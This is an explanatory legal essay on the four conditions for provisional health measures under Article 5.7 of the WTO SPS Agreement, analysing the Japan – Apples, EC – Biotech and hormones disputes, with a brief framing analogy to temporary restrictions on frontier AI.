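# The four conditions for provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, and whether temporary frontier AI restrictions could meet them

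## What Article 5.7 allows and when a government needs it

Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) lets a government restrict trade on health grounds before the science is complete. The government may do so only where the evidence is too weak for a proper risk assessment, and it must base the restriction on the information it has. It must then look for better information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. "Sanitary" refers to the health of people and animals and "phytosanitary" to the health of plants, so the agreement does not cover software. But governments face a similar decision about whether to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before anyone can measure its danger well. The conditions of Article 5.7 can serve as a test for such restrictions,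 though only by analogy.

### The agreement and its disputes

The SPS Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, on the same day as the World Trade Organization (WTO), and binds every WTO Member, whether a state or a customs territory. Its negotiators were also opening up farm trade, and they did not want governments to use health rules to take back what they had conceded on agriculture, as Prévost (2003) explains in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a training module for the UN's trade and development body. Health rules make good cover for protectionism because outsiders find the technical case for them hard to check. The older trade treaty, the GATT, already had an exception for measures necessary to protect life or health, but governments took only one dispute under it to a panel in 47 years, according to the WTO Secretariat's booklet *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. In the first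 15 years of the SPS Agreement, they lodged almost 40 complaints.

A rule is an SPS measure if its purpose is one of those listed in Annex A of the agreement. These are protecting people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed; protecting animals or plants from pests and diseases; protecting people from diseases that animals and plants carry; and preventing other damage from the spread of pests. The Member must be acting to prevent harm within its own territory. The rule can take any form, including an import ban, a quarantine requirement or a sampling method. In the WTO booklet's example, a limit on fertilizer residue in food is an SPS measure, while a rule protecting farmers who handle fertilizer falls under a separate and looser agreement on technical barriers to trade. A health warning on a cigarette packet also falls under that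 agreement, because cigarettes are not food.

The SPS Agreement also applies to rules that treat domestic and foreign goods alike, if those rules affect international trade. If another country complains that a rule lacks scientific support, the government cannot defend the rule by showing that it is equally strict with its own farmers.

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, and they must first try to settle them through consultations. If that fails, the complaining government can ask for a panel, which hears the case first and may consult scientific experts. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal. WTO Members adopt the ruling unless they all agree to reject it. If the ruling finds that a measure breaks WTO rules, the government responsible has to bring it into line with them, which may mean changing or dropping it.

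The appeal stage no longer works. Guaranteed two-tier dispute settlement ended on 11 December 2019, according to *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The United States has since kept the Appellate Body's seats empty, and it has now blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody will hear it. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes the United States doing this with a January 2026 ruling against its clean-energy subsidies. The leading interpretations of Article 5.7 therefore all date from the years when the Appellate Body still sat, and come mainly from four reports between 1998 and 2008.

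### The ordinary route: evidence and a risk assessment

Most health measures do not need Article 5.7 at all. They stand or fall under Articles 2.2 and 5.1.

Article 2.2 forbids a Member to maintain an SPS measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows. The Appellate Body interpreted "sufficient" in *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* (1999), usually called *Japan – Agricultural Products II*. The United States had challenged Japan's requirement that exporters prove their quarantine treatment separately for each variety of fruit that might carry the codling moth. The Appellate Body said there must be a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the evidence, and that whether one exists depends on the features of the measure and the quality and quantity of the science. The same studies might therefore support an inspection requirement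 but not a ban.

Japan argued that Article 2.2 should directly catch only measures whose evidence was "patently" insufficient. The Appellate Body found no basis for that in the text. It also pointed out that a very loose reading of Article 2.2 would make Article 5.7 meaningless. No government would need the exemption if thin evidence could count as sufficient.

Article 5.1 applies the same idea to how a government reaches its decision. A Member must base its measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". In *EC – Hormones* (1998), a case about the European Communities' ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, the Appellate Body read this together with Article 2.2 and held that the results of the assessment must reasonably support the measure. A government may still follow a minority opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. It may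 also borrow an assessment from another Member or an international organization, though Prévost cautions that the assessment has to fit the borrowing country's situation. The assessment can also cover matters outside the laboratory. Article 5.2 requires Members to take account of inspection methods and ecological conditions, among other things, and the Appellate Body has allowed them to consider the risk that farmers will misuse a substance.

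What a risk assessment must contain depends on the kind of risk. Annex A, paragraph 4, defines two.

For pests and diseases, the Member must evaluate the likelihood that the pest or disease will enter, establish itself or spread, along with the biological and economic consequences. The Appellate Body equates likelihood with probability, so showing that entry is possible is not enough. The Member must also evaluate that likelihood "according to the sanitary or phytosanitary measures which might be applied", which means comparing the risk under different measures.

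For food-borne risks, the Member must evaluate the *potential* for adverse effects on human or animal health. "Potential" is weaker than "likelihood", and in *EC – Hormones* the Appellate Body objected when the panel treated it as a synonym for "probability". This definition also does not include economic consequences. Prévost thinks the drafters probably meant to require less where human health is more likely to be at stake. That seems right, since Article 5.3 likewise requires Members to weigh economic factors only for risks to animals and plants.

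Neither definition sets a minimum size of risk, and under both the assessor may describe the risk in words instead of numbers. But the assessment has to be specific. Japan's assessment of fire blight, a disease of apple trees, failed on that ground before the panel in *Japan – Apples*. According to the WTO appeal report of 2003, the panel objected that Japan had not separated the risk from imported apples from the risk from other carriers of the disease, some of them more dangerous. Japan had noted that apples might bring the disease in but had not properly evaluated how probable that was, and it had not considered measures other than its own. The European Communities' studies of hormones were also not specific enough, because they did not address the cancer risk from hormone residues in the meat of cattle treated to promote growth.

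Each Member still sets its own level of protection and may aim for zero risk. But it must show that there is a real risk to protect against. Science can never rule out every conceivable harm from a substance, and that purely theoretical doubt cannot support a measure under Article 5.1.

### The text of Article 5.7

Article 5.7 consists of two sentences. The first grants a permission and the second attaches duties to it.

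Under the first sentence of Article 5.7, a government may adopt provisional measures "in cases where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The Appellate Body reads this to mean insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, so the phrase refers back to Article 5.1 and to the definitions in Annex A.

In that situation a Member "may provisionally adopt" an SPS measure. The word "may" leaves the choice to the Member, and "provisionally" means the measure is temporary from the day it is adopted.

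The measure must rest on "available pertinent information", such as information from the relevant international organizations or from other Members' SPS measures. The drafters used "information" here instead of "scientific evidence". A government acting under Article 5.7 cannot have a full scientific case, because the article applies only when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must have some information that bears on the risk.

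The second sentence begins with "In such circumstances", which ties it to the first. From here on the verb is "shall", so the Member must "seek to obtain the additional information" that it needs for "a more objective assessment of risk". Seeking means making an effort, and the WTO report of 1999 confirms that the text prescribes no particular results and no procedure for collecting the information. But the information must help the Member carry out the risk assessment that it could not carry out before.

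Finally, the Member must review the measure "accordingly within a reasonable period of time". The word "accordingly" ties the review to the new information, so renewing a measure without considering that information would probably not qualify. The agreement sets no fixed period. What is reasonable depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get and the characteristics of the measure.

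Governments often act under Article 5.7 in a hurry, but the SPS Agreement deals with urgency separately, in Annex B. Annex B lets a Member skip some of the usual steps of advance notice when a health problem arises suddenly. According to a WTO Secretariat introduction reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the government may then act without delay, but it must notify the other Members immediately and still consider their comments. This relaxes the duty to consult before acting but not the duty to have evidence, so an urgent measure without sufficient evidence still has to meet the terms of Article 5.7.

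### Four conditions, all of them necessary

In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* the Appellate Body divided the two sentences into four requirements, and panels have worked with that division ever since. To adopt a provisional measure, a Member must meet two conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The measure rests on available pertinent information.

To keep the measure in place, it must meet two more:

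3. The Member seeks the additional information that a more objective risk assessment requires.
4. The Member reviews the measure in the light of that information within a reasonable period of time.

A measure can therefore be lawful when it is adopted and become unlawful later, even if its wording stays the same, because the government stopped working on the problem.

The Appellate Body made a small error in the first item of its original list, quoting the treaty as "relevant scientific *information* is insufficient" where the treaty has "evidence". It used the right word in the WTO report on *Japan – Apples*. In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), a WTO report on a later round of the hormones dispute, it copied the old list with the error, then returned to "evidence" in the next paragraph. No case has been decided on this error, but it is worth correcting because the first sentence of Article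 5.7 depends on the contrast between the two words. If information itself had to be insufficient, it would be odd to require the measure to rest on information.

The four conditions are cumulative, so a Member must meet all of them. Japan challenged this in 1999, arguing that the exception in Article 2.2 referred only to the first sentence of Article 5.7. A government with insufficient evidence and some pertinent information would then have been exempt from Article 2.2 whether or not it did any further research. The Appellate Body rejected the argument because Article 2.2 refers to the whole of Article 5.7, and the words "In such circumstances" join that article's two sentences. If Japan had won, a provisional measure could have stayed in force indefinitely without violating Article 2.2.

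A measure that fails any one condition fails Article 5.7, so a panel may start with any of them. The panel in *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, which reported in October 1998, started with the second sentence of Article 5.7. It found that Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed its rule in time, and never decided whether the evidence had been insufficient. The Appellate Body approved this approach. The *Japan – Apples* panel started with the evidence on fire blight, found it sufficient, and stopped there. This is efficient but leaves gaps in the case law, because a government that loses on one condition may not learn whether it met the other three.

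A government that loses under Article 5.7 can still try to defend its measure under the ordinary rules by arguing that it rests on sufficient evidence. This seldom helps, because governments that plead insufficient evidence have usually done so as a fallback. The Appellate Body calls Article 5.7 a "qualified exemption" from Article 2.2, but it is less settled which side must prove that the exemption applies.

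### What became of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious threat without waiting for conclusive scientific proof. The principle resembles Article 5.7, but the European Communities could not use that article in *EC – Hormones* because it had classed its hormone ban as final, not provisional. It argued instead that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, and that panels should read the duty to assess risks in light of that principle. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle of law. Canada took a middle position and called it an emerging principle.

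The Appellate Body declined to settle the precautionary principle's status in general international law, which it thought "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It accepted that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, as do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognize a Member's right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. But it found that the drafters had not written the principle into the SPS Agreement as a ground for excusing measures that breach its other duties. The principle therefore could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2, and the European ban still needed a risk assessment. A year later, Japan made a similar argument about Article 2.2, and the Appellate Body rejected it too.

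In a passage more favorable to cautious governments, the *Hormones* report says that a panel judging whether evidence is sufficient should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where the damage could be irreversible, such as loss of life. This affects how a panel weighs the evidence, but evidence is still required, and it is hard to say how much difference the passage makes in practice.

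Prévost (2005), writing after *Japan – Apples*, observes that the SPS Agreement was not specifically intended to incorporate the precautionary principle, even though Article 5.7 reflects it in some form. A government that wants to be cautious has more definite tools under the agreement than the principle itself. It can build safety margins into its risk assessment and choose a strict level of protection. When it cannot complete a risk assessment, it can rely on Article 5.7, subject to that article's conditions.

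### Which rule applies

A government may not restrict an imported food under Article 5.1 or Article 5.7 if its only basis for concern is that no food can be proved perfectly safe. It would have no identifiable risk to assess under Article 5.1 and no pertinent information to act on under Article 5.7.

If there is some sign of a risk and the evidence would allow a risk assessment of the relevant kind, Article 5.1 requires the government to base its measure on one, and Article 5.7 is not available. According to the WTO report of 2008, the state of the evidence determines which provision applies, so a government cannot choose Article 5.7 merely to avoid doing an assessment.

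Article 5.7 applies when the evidence does not allow a risk assessment. The government may then act on what it already knows, but it must continue its research and keep the measure under review for as long as the measure lasts.

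## Condition one: the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment

The Appellate Body defined insufficient evidence under Article 5.7 in *Japan – Apples* (2003), in which the United States challenged Japan's rules for keeping out a plant disease. No panel had ruled on the question before that case, although the SPS Agreement had taken effect eight years earlier. Japan lost because of what scientists already knew about the disease.

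### Fire blight and Japan's rules for American apples

Fire blight is a bacterial disease that withers and darkens the infected parts of a plant. The bacterium, *Erwinia amylovora*, attacks apples, pears, quinces, loquats and several garden plants. Infected fruit oozes bacteria, which wind, rain, insects or birds carry to open flowers, where they enter the plant. The disease was first reported in New York State in 1793. It had reached New Zealand by 1919, Great Britain by 1957 and Egypt by 1964, and later spread across much of Europe. Japan maintained that nobody knew how it had crossed the oceans. Japan also said that it had never had the disease, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the dispute.

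Japanese law bans imports of plants that can host any of 15 pests, including fire blight. According to the WTO panel report, Japan lifts the ban for a product only if the exporting government proposes safeguards and proves that they protect Japan as well as a ban would. Japan began admitting American apples on these terms in 1994, and by the time of the dispute it imposed ten requirements on them.

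The apples had to come from orchards that American officials had designated as free of fire blight, and only orchards in Washington and Oregon then qualified. The orchard could not contain any blighted plants or any host plants other than apple trees. It needed a 500-meter buffer zone, and one blighted tree there disqualified the whole orchard. Inspectors had to check both at least three times a year (at blossom, when the fruit was small, and at harvest) and again after any strong storm. After harvest, packers had to soak the apples in a chlorine solution for at least a minute, disinfect the containers and the packing house, and keep fruit for Japan apart from other fruit. American officials then had to certify the apples, and Japanese officials had to confirm the certification and inspect the packing facilities.

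The United States asked for a panel in May 2002. It agreed that fire blight is a serious disease and that Japan may protect itself against it. But it said that it exported only "mature, symptomless" apples, meaning ripe fruit with no sign of disease, and that such apples do not spread fire blight. Japan replied that the rules came from American proposals, so the United States could hardly claim that they had lacked evidence from the beginning. The United States said it had accepted the rules in 1994 only because the alternative was a complete ban.

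Japan also argued that it had to guard against mistakes, such as someone packing an unripe or damaged apple by accident. In November 2002, a shipment of apples from Washington State to Taiwan had contained codling moth larvae. The panel accepted that Japan could consider such errors, so it examined the risk from all apples, not only ripe, healthy ones.

### What the experts told the panel

An imported apple can start an outbreak only if it carries the bacteria, the bacteria survive storage and shipping, and they then reach a plant that can catch the disease. The panel went through these steps with the scientific experts it had appointed.

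The panel found that ripe apples without symptoms are unlikely to be infected with fire blight. The evidence did not support the idea that they carry the bacteria inside, and bacteria on the skin are very rare. Unripe apples can be infected, and the bacteria in an infected apple can survive handling, storage and transport. But the bacteria would still have to reach a host plant in Japan through a further series of events, which the panel considered unlikely and no experiment had shown to happen. The panel concluded that the evidence pointed to a negligible risk from apples of any kind.

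The United States and the experts cited direct evidence from studies of 30,900 ripe, healthy-looking apples picked within 300 meters of a source of fire blight, some from trees right beside one. None of the apples the researchers put in cool storage developed symptoms, and none of those they sliced open yielded the bacterium.

The buffer zone had little scientific support. Japan cited studies by Meijneke and by Zeller that recommended 500 meters, but these dealt with eradicating outbreaks in Europe, not with keeping export fruit clean. Another study Japan relied on found that the bacterium spread 250 meters in humid weather. Japan also pointed out that the United States required a 400-meter zone against citrus canker, but the experts said that fire blight spreads differently. One of them, Ian Smith, thought it almost impossible for bacteria from outside an orchard to infect its fruit in the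 same season, because the disease would first have to establish itself in the orchard. All the experts thought three inspections a year were more than necessary.

The panel found that Japan's rules, taken as a whole, were clearly disproportionate to the risk and so had no rational relationship to the evidence. Japan was therefore maintaining them without sufficient scientific evidence, which breached Article 2.2 unless Article 5.7 applied.

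The experts were, however, uncomfortable with Japan removing all of its protections at once, and they thought it sensible not to export apples from severely blighted orchards. Japan relied heavily on these views on appeal. The United States answered that they were policy judgments, as the experts had acknowledged, and so were not scientific evidence.

### Evidence can be plentiful and still not support a measure

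Japan mainly argued that it had enough evidence for its rules. It pleaded Article 5.7 only as a fallback, and the panel required Japan to establish it. At first sight this looks easy, because if the panel had just found that Japan lacked sufficient evidence under Article 2.2, the evidence would seem to be insufficient under Article 5.7 as well.

The panel rejected that inference. Under Article 2.2, a panel asks whether the evidence supports the particular measure. Under Article 5.7, it asks whether all the relevant evidence on the risk, including evidence that contradicts the government's position, is too weak for a risk assessment. A measure can therefore fail under Article 2.2 because good evidence weighs against it. This was roughly Japan's situation, since it had a wealth of evidence, most of which suggested that apples do not spread fire blight.

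The panel observed that studies and practical experience of fire blight had accumulated for 200 years. In its view, the drafters had designed Article 5.7 for situations with "little, or no, reliable evidence" on the subject. The panel read "relevant scientific evidence" as evidence in general on the question at issue, whether apple fruit transmits fire blight. It added that Japan would lose even on a narrower reading, because there was also a large volume of evidence on the specific points Japan had raised.

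### The Appellate Body's test

On appeal, Japan argued that scientists can study a disease for centuries and still know little about some part of it, and that Article 5.7 should cover such gaps. It also argued that Article 5.7 is an exemption from Article 2.2, which concerns the evidence for a particular measure, so a panel applying Article 5.7 should ask whether evidence is lacking on a particular measure or risk, not on the subject in general.

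The Appellate Body thought this contrast between general and specific evidence did not matter. Its reasoning, in paragraph 179 of the WTO appeal report, begins with the words "relevant" and "insufficient". Both words imply a relationship to something else, so a panel has to ask what question the evidence is relevant to and what purpose it is insufficient for.

The Appellate Body looked at the surrounding text to identify the purpose. The title of Article 5 refers to the assessment of risk, and the Appellate Body regarded the duty to assess risk in Article 5.1 as a key one that affects how to read the rest of the article. The second sentence of Article 5.7 also refers to a "more objective assessment of risk". The United States had similarly argued that the duty in that sentence to seek the information necessary for an assessment makes sense only if that information is missing when the government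 acts.

The Appellate Body tied the condition to Article 5.1. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms".

The phrase "in quantitative or qualitative terms" could describe the assessment, which can express the risk in numbers or in words, or the evidence, which can fall short in quantity or in quality. The second reading fits better with the rest of the ruling, since the Appellate Body went straight on to the panel's findings about the large quantity and high quality of the fire blight research. On either reading, evidence does not count as insufficient just because nobody can put a number on the risk.

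The Appellate Body then asked whether the evidence allowed an assessor to evaluate how likely fire blight was to enter, establish itself or spread in Japan through American apples. The panel had found plenty of good evidence, in which the experts had strong and growing confidence. It had found the same on Japan's more specific questions, about bacteria inside ripe fruit and the last steps by which the disease might reach a Japanese plant. Japan had not persuaded the panel that this research was inconclusive or unreliable. The Appellate Body therefore upheld the panel's result on the ground that an assessment was possible and Article 5.7 did not apply.

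Japan also argued that the panel should not have relied on the 200-year history of research, because the United States had never raised that history as an objection. The Appellate Body dismissed this procedural complaint, finding that the panel was free to make the remark because it was relevant and supported by the evidence.

A specific gap in knowledge can still meet this condition if it prevents a risk assessment. Suppose that scientists have thoroughly studied how a disease behaves in an orchard but have never examined whether it survives on fruit. A government considering a restriction on the fruit could reasonably say that the evidence is insufficient. By contrast, scientists did not know how fire blight had crossed the oceans, but that gap did not help Japan. The United States argued that it had no bearing on ripe apples because researchers had tested such apples directly, and the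 outcome is consistent with that argument.

The test also depends on whether the evidence would allow an adequate risk assessment, so a government cannot meet it by doing its own assessment badly. Japan's 1999 assessment had failed under Article 5.1, but the evidence for a better one was available.

Because the test relies on Annex A's definition of a risk assessment, it may also work differently for different risks. If assessing the potential for harm from food takes less evidence than assessing the likelihood that a pest will spread, Article 5.7 should become unavailable sooner for food-borne risks, and governments would find it easier to rely on Article 5.1. This seems to follow from the definition, though the Appellate Body did not discuss it in *Japan – Apples*, which concerned only a plant disease.

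### New and unresolved uncertainty

Japan also distinguished "new uncertainty", which arises when someone identifies a new risk on which there is little or no reliable evidence, from "unresolved uncertainty", which remains despite long research. It argued that the panel had limited Article 5.7 to new uncertainty without any basis in the text. Japan considered fire blight mainly a case of unresolved uncertainty, because two centuries of research had not settled every question about how it spreads.

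Japan also argued that the case involved some new uncertainty, because if it had to relax its rules, apples would arrive under conditions nobody had observed, and there would be little or no evidence about the resulting risk. The United States called this speculation and said that on such a reading the exception "would swallow the whole of the SPS Agreement". This objection seems right, because any government with a long-standing ban could say that nobody knows what would happen without it, and the argument would seem stronger the longer the ban had lasted. The Appellate Body did not address Japan's argument separately.

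The Appellate Body rejected Japan's approach as a whole. It held in paragraph 184 that insufficient scientific evidence triggers Article 5.7 and scientific uncertainty does not, because the text refers only to insufficient evidence and the two concepts "are not interchangeable".

The Appellate Body based this on the wording alone, but there is also a practical reason for it. Some doubt always remains, so if uncertainty were enough, members could invoke Article 5.7 for any product at any time. Assessors also routinely work with uncertainty. They can conclude that a disease is unlikely to enter a country without being sure that it won't, so their uncertainty does not show that they were unable to do the assessment.

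In paragraph 185, however, the Appellate Body added a qualification. Japan had understood the panel to exclude from Article 5.7 every case with more than a little evidence. The Appellate Body pointed to the word "reliable" in the panel's phrase "little, or no, reliable evidence". Article 5.7 can therefore still apply when extensive research has not produced reliable or conclusive results. The panel had already said this in response to the parties' comments on its draft report.

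This gave Japan part of what it wanted on the law, although it lost on the facts. Japan had defined unresolved uncertainty as uncertainty that the evidence has been unable to resolve, and the Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 may cover a question that a lot of evidence has failed to resolve. These descriptions are very close, so uncertainty and insufficiency are harder to separate in practice than the ruling suggests. The distinction depends on whether an assessor could still reach an adequate view of the risk, as the experts plainly could with fire blight.

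### When scientists disagree

The Article 5.7 ruling in *Japan – Apples* concerns uncertainty, not disagreement among scientists. The Appellate Body addressed disagreement five years later, in paragraph 677 of its report on *US – Continued Suspension*, and said that it does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. It had already ruled that a government can base a proper risk assessment on a minority view, so a split among scientists does not necessarily make an assessment impossible.

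But some scientific disagreements do make the evidence insufficient. In the same paragraph, the Appellate Body described a situation in which a respected scientific view calls into question how the evidence relates to the conclusions about risk, so that nobody can make a sufficiently objective assessment from the existing evidence. A government may then adopt a provisional measure based on that view.

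Suppose that one toxicologist thinks a residue in meat is harmless and another thinks it causes cancer at low doses. Either opinion could support a risk assessment, so the government should rely on Article 5.1. Now suppose that a third toxicologist, equally respected, argues that the animal studies cannot support any estimate of the risk, because they all used doses from which nobody can draw conclusions about people. If her criticism is strong enough to prevent an objective assessment, Article 5.7 becomes available. Evidence that was once sufficient can also become insufficient when new findings undermine it.

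The European Communities tried to go further in that case, arguing that if a measure is not based on a risk assessment, the evidence must be insufficient. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a good assessment may not confirm the risk, or may find a risk small enough for the government to tolerate. The evidence is then sufficient, but it gives the government no reason for a restriction.

### Is the test too strict?

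Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law after Japan-Apples?*, calls the test "unobjectionable" as long as it is read alongside the rule on minority opinions. She thinks Japan was wrong to fear that no provision of the SPS Agreement would cover unresolved uncertainty. A government can use Article 5.7 when questions remain open because the research is unreliable or inconclusive, and it can follow a respected minority under Article 5.1 when they remain open because good scientists disagree. A government that simply dislikes what the research shows can use neither article, which guards against protectionism.

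This is mostly convincing, but in 2005 it left a gap. A minority opinion helps under Article 5.1 only if it provides material for a risk assessment. The toxicologist who rejects all the existing studies provides none, so a government that trusted her could not have used her opinion under that article. The 2008 ruling fills this gap by allowing a government to rely on her view when it invokes Article 5.7.

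A more difficult objection concerns the kind of uncertainty governments face. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they do not. A bet on a fair die involves risk, while a bet on the color of a ball drawn from a box with unknown contents involves ambiguity, and many people will pay to avoid the second kind of bet. Governments may also have good reason to treat risk and ambiguity differently.

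Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of one pest entering a country at about 1 in 10,000. For another pest, they can only narrow the chance to between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. They could write an assessment for both, since the SPS Agreement lets them describe a risk in words. A panel might therefore find the evidence sufficient in both cases and treat the second pest's wide range as mere uncertainty. Yet the second pest seems well suited to the temporary restriction and further research that Article 5.7 provides for.

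One answer is that the government can still act under Article 5.1 by setting out the whole range in its assessment, choosing a high level of protection and adding a safety margin. That may be enough to protect the country, but the rule would then oddly place a case that badly needs more research under Article 5.1, which, unlike Article 5.7, does not expressly require the government to seek better evidence.

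The other answer is that a range this wide is not an *adequate* assessment, so Article 5.7 applies. This is the better reading, because it gives meaning to the word "adequate" and fits with the qualification about inconclusive research. But the Appellate Body never explained how wide a range can be before an assessment stops being adequate. Its later phrase, a "sufficiently objective conclusion" about risk, is no more precise. The fire blight case did not test this, since the experts agreed that the risk from ripe apples was very low.

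Prévost's own criticism concerns the panel's discretion in weighing evidence. Japan had also argued on appeal that the panel should have given more weight to the experts' words of caution. The Appellate Body replied that this was within the panel's discretion, and that Japan had not shown that the panel's assessment lacked objectivity. A panel therefore need not err on the side of safety when it finds facts. Prévost thinks this is unwise in practice, because a government that sincerely believes in a risk will be slow to give up its protection just because a panel disagrees. The criticism also applies to the first condition, since whether evidence allows an adequate assessment depends largely on how much weight a panel gives to doubts about that evidence.

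Japan's next steps support her point. By her account, it eased only three of its requirements and cited new studies to defend the rest. The United States went back to the WTO, and a second panel found, in a report dated 23 June 2005, that Japan was still breaking the rules. The two governments then reached a settlement in which Japan dropped every requirement that did not help ensure that imported apples were ripe and symptomless.

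### Sorting four cases

Imagine that a government is thinking about restricting imports of a fruit because it might carry a mold that kills trees. Whether the evidence is insufficient depends on what research exists:

- Nobody has studied whether the fruit carries the mold. The evidence is insufficient, so the first condition is met. The government still needs some information that points to a risk, such as reports of dying trees near places that handle the fruit.
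- There are 40 studies, but most used tiny samples and their results disappear when other laboratories repeat the work. The evidence is still insufficient if nobody can make an adequate assessment from it. The government should be able to say what is wrong with the studies, because their number alone will make a panel skeptical.
- Several good studies find that the fruit spreads the mold, and several equally good ones find that it does not. The evidence is normally sufficient. The government can do a risk assessment that relies on the studies it finds more persuasive, even if most scientists prefer the others, and act under Article 5.1. It can turn to Article 5.7 only if a respected scientific view shows that the studies cannot support an objective assessment at all.
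- The good studies agree. The evidence is sufficient, whatever they have found. If they show that the fruit is likely to spread the mold, the government can restrict it on the basis of a risk assessment. If they show that the risk is negligible, the government is in the same position as Japan and cannot use Article 5.7 to keep the fruit out.

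## When new findings make earlier evidence insufficient

A government may approve a product on the basis of a risk assessment and later learn of findings that cast doubt on that assessment. If the findings are too limited to support a new assessment, the government would struggle to justify a restriction under Article 5.1 and needs to know whether it can use Article 5.7 instead. This question came up in two disputes, one about genetically modified crops and the other about hormones in beef.

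### Nine bans on approved crops

In *EC – Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged how the European Communities (EC) regulated genetically modified crops, including a general halt to new approvals. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the panel treated the halt as a procedural decision rather than an SPS measure.

The ruling on Article 5.7 concerned nine national bans or restrictions on crops that the EC had already approved. *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* (Mercurio and Shao, 2010) lists three in Austria, all on maize, two in France, on oilseed rape, and one each in Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. Italy's single measure covered four kinds of maize.

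EC law allowed member countries to take such safeguard measures even against approved crops. But before each of these crops was approved, one member country's authority and then an EC scientific committee had assessed it, and neither had found a risk to health or the environment. The EC therefore had to defend bans that its own scientists had considered unnecessary.

The panel applied the *Japan – Apples* definition, under which evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Because the committees had done risk assessments, the panel presumed that the evidence was sufficient, and it found that the EC had not shown otherwise. The EC therefore could not rely on Article 5.7. The bans also failed under Article 5.1, because a government can hardly base a ban on an assessment that found the product safe.

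Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, uses the Greek ban on Topas, a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape, to show what was wrong with this reasoning. Some Greeks gather and eat wild plants that might cross with Topas. Greece said that nobody could predict how eating wild plants with the resistance trait would affect people, and that the original assessment had ignored this danger. An EC committee reviewed Greece's information in 1999 and concluded that it was not new scientific information that would change the assessment. The panel took this as confirmation that the evidence was sufficient.

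Lang objects that the committee had decided only whether Greece's information was a reason to change the assessment. The panel needed to know whether the assessment had covered the danger from wild plants and, if not, whether there was enough evidence to assess that danger. An assessment of some of a product's risks does not show that scientists could assess all of them.

Mercurio and Shao read the panel as holding that once someone has assessed a product, the evidence on it stays sufficient forever. Lang's milder reading fits the report better because the panel spoke only of a presumption, which a government can in principle rebut. But the Greek case suggests that rebutting it would have been hard. Nobody appealed, so the Appellate Body did not consider the question until the hormones dispute returned two years later.

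### The EC's new studies and its provisional ban

After the EC lost *EC – Hormones* in 1998, it commissioned 17 studies on the hormones that farmers use to make cattle grow faster. Its scientific committee on veterinary measures and public health reviewed the results, along with other published research. The WTO appeal report of 2008 describes the committee's findings.

On 30 April 1999, the committee reported that six hormones posed a risk to consumers, though the evidence was more conclusive for some than for others. It could not quantify the risk or set a safe threshold for any of them. The EC treated the evidence on estradiol as enough for a full risk assessment but considered the information on the other five inadequate. Two of these, testosterone and progesterone, occur naturally in the body, and the other three, zeranol, trenbolone acetate and melengestrol acetate, are synthetic.

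The committee reviewed its opinion in 2000 and 2002 and did not change its conclusions. In 2000 it noted obvious gaps in what scientists knew about how cattle break the hormones down and where the residues end up. In 2002 it found no new data on testosterone and progesterone in beef, and only weak signs that the synthetic hormones damage genes. But zeranol and trenbolone seemed to break down in more complicated ways than scientists had assumed. In rabbit experiments, all three synthetic hormones crossed the placenta easily and affected fetal development at the doses used.

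In Directive 2003/74/EC, the EC permanently banned meat from cattle treated with estradiol and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones. The EC said the directive complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept the trade sanctions they had imposed after that ruling. The EC then challenged those sanctions as the complainant in *US – Continued Suspension*.

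International assessments and the EC's own earlier position made its case harder. JECFA, an expert committee that advises the UN's food and health agencies, had assessed all five hormones. Based on that work, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had adopted standards for four of them and was drafting one for the fifth, melengestrol acetate. The United States also pointed out that in the first hormones case the EC itself had called the evidence on these five hormones sufficient for a risk assessment.

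### The "critical mass" test

In March 2008, the panel accepted that sufficient evidence can later become insufficient. But because international standards and a good deal of sound research already existed, it required "a critical mass" of new evidence that called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge".

The panel applied this test to six gaps that the EC said affected all five hormones, then to others specific to particular hormones. One of the six was the effect on children before puberty, who produce very little sex hormone of their own. In 1994, Klein and colleagues had described a laboratory test for estradiol that was 100 times as sensitive as the usual one. With it, they measured much lower levels in children than researchers had found before. If children have less estradiol than JECFA assumed, the residue in beef is larger in proportion to what their bodies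 produce and may matter more.

One of the panel's experts, Dr. Sippell, called the new kind of test a "quantum leap", but the panel concluded that the fundamental precepts still held. The study had measured estradiol, which was not among the five hormones under the provisional ban, and the EC's own committee had noted in 2002 that nobody had yet validated the method. Another expert, Dr. Boobis, also questioned the method.

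Another alleged gap concerned dose response, the relation between the amount of a substance and its effect. JECFA had identified a dose response for all five hormones. The EC argued that JECFA's findings were unreliable because it had overestimated how much hormone children produce. The panel rejected this argument because it had already rejected the evidence for the overestimate. Its doubts about one study thus led it to reject two of the six alleged gaps.

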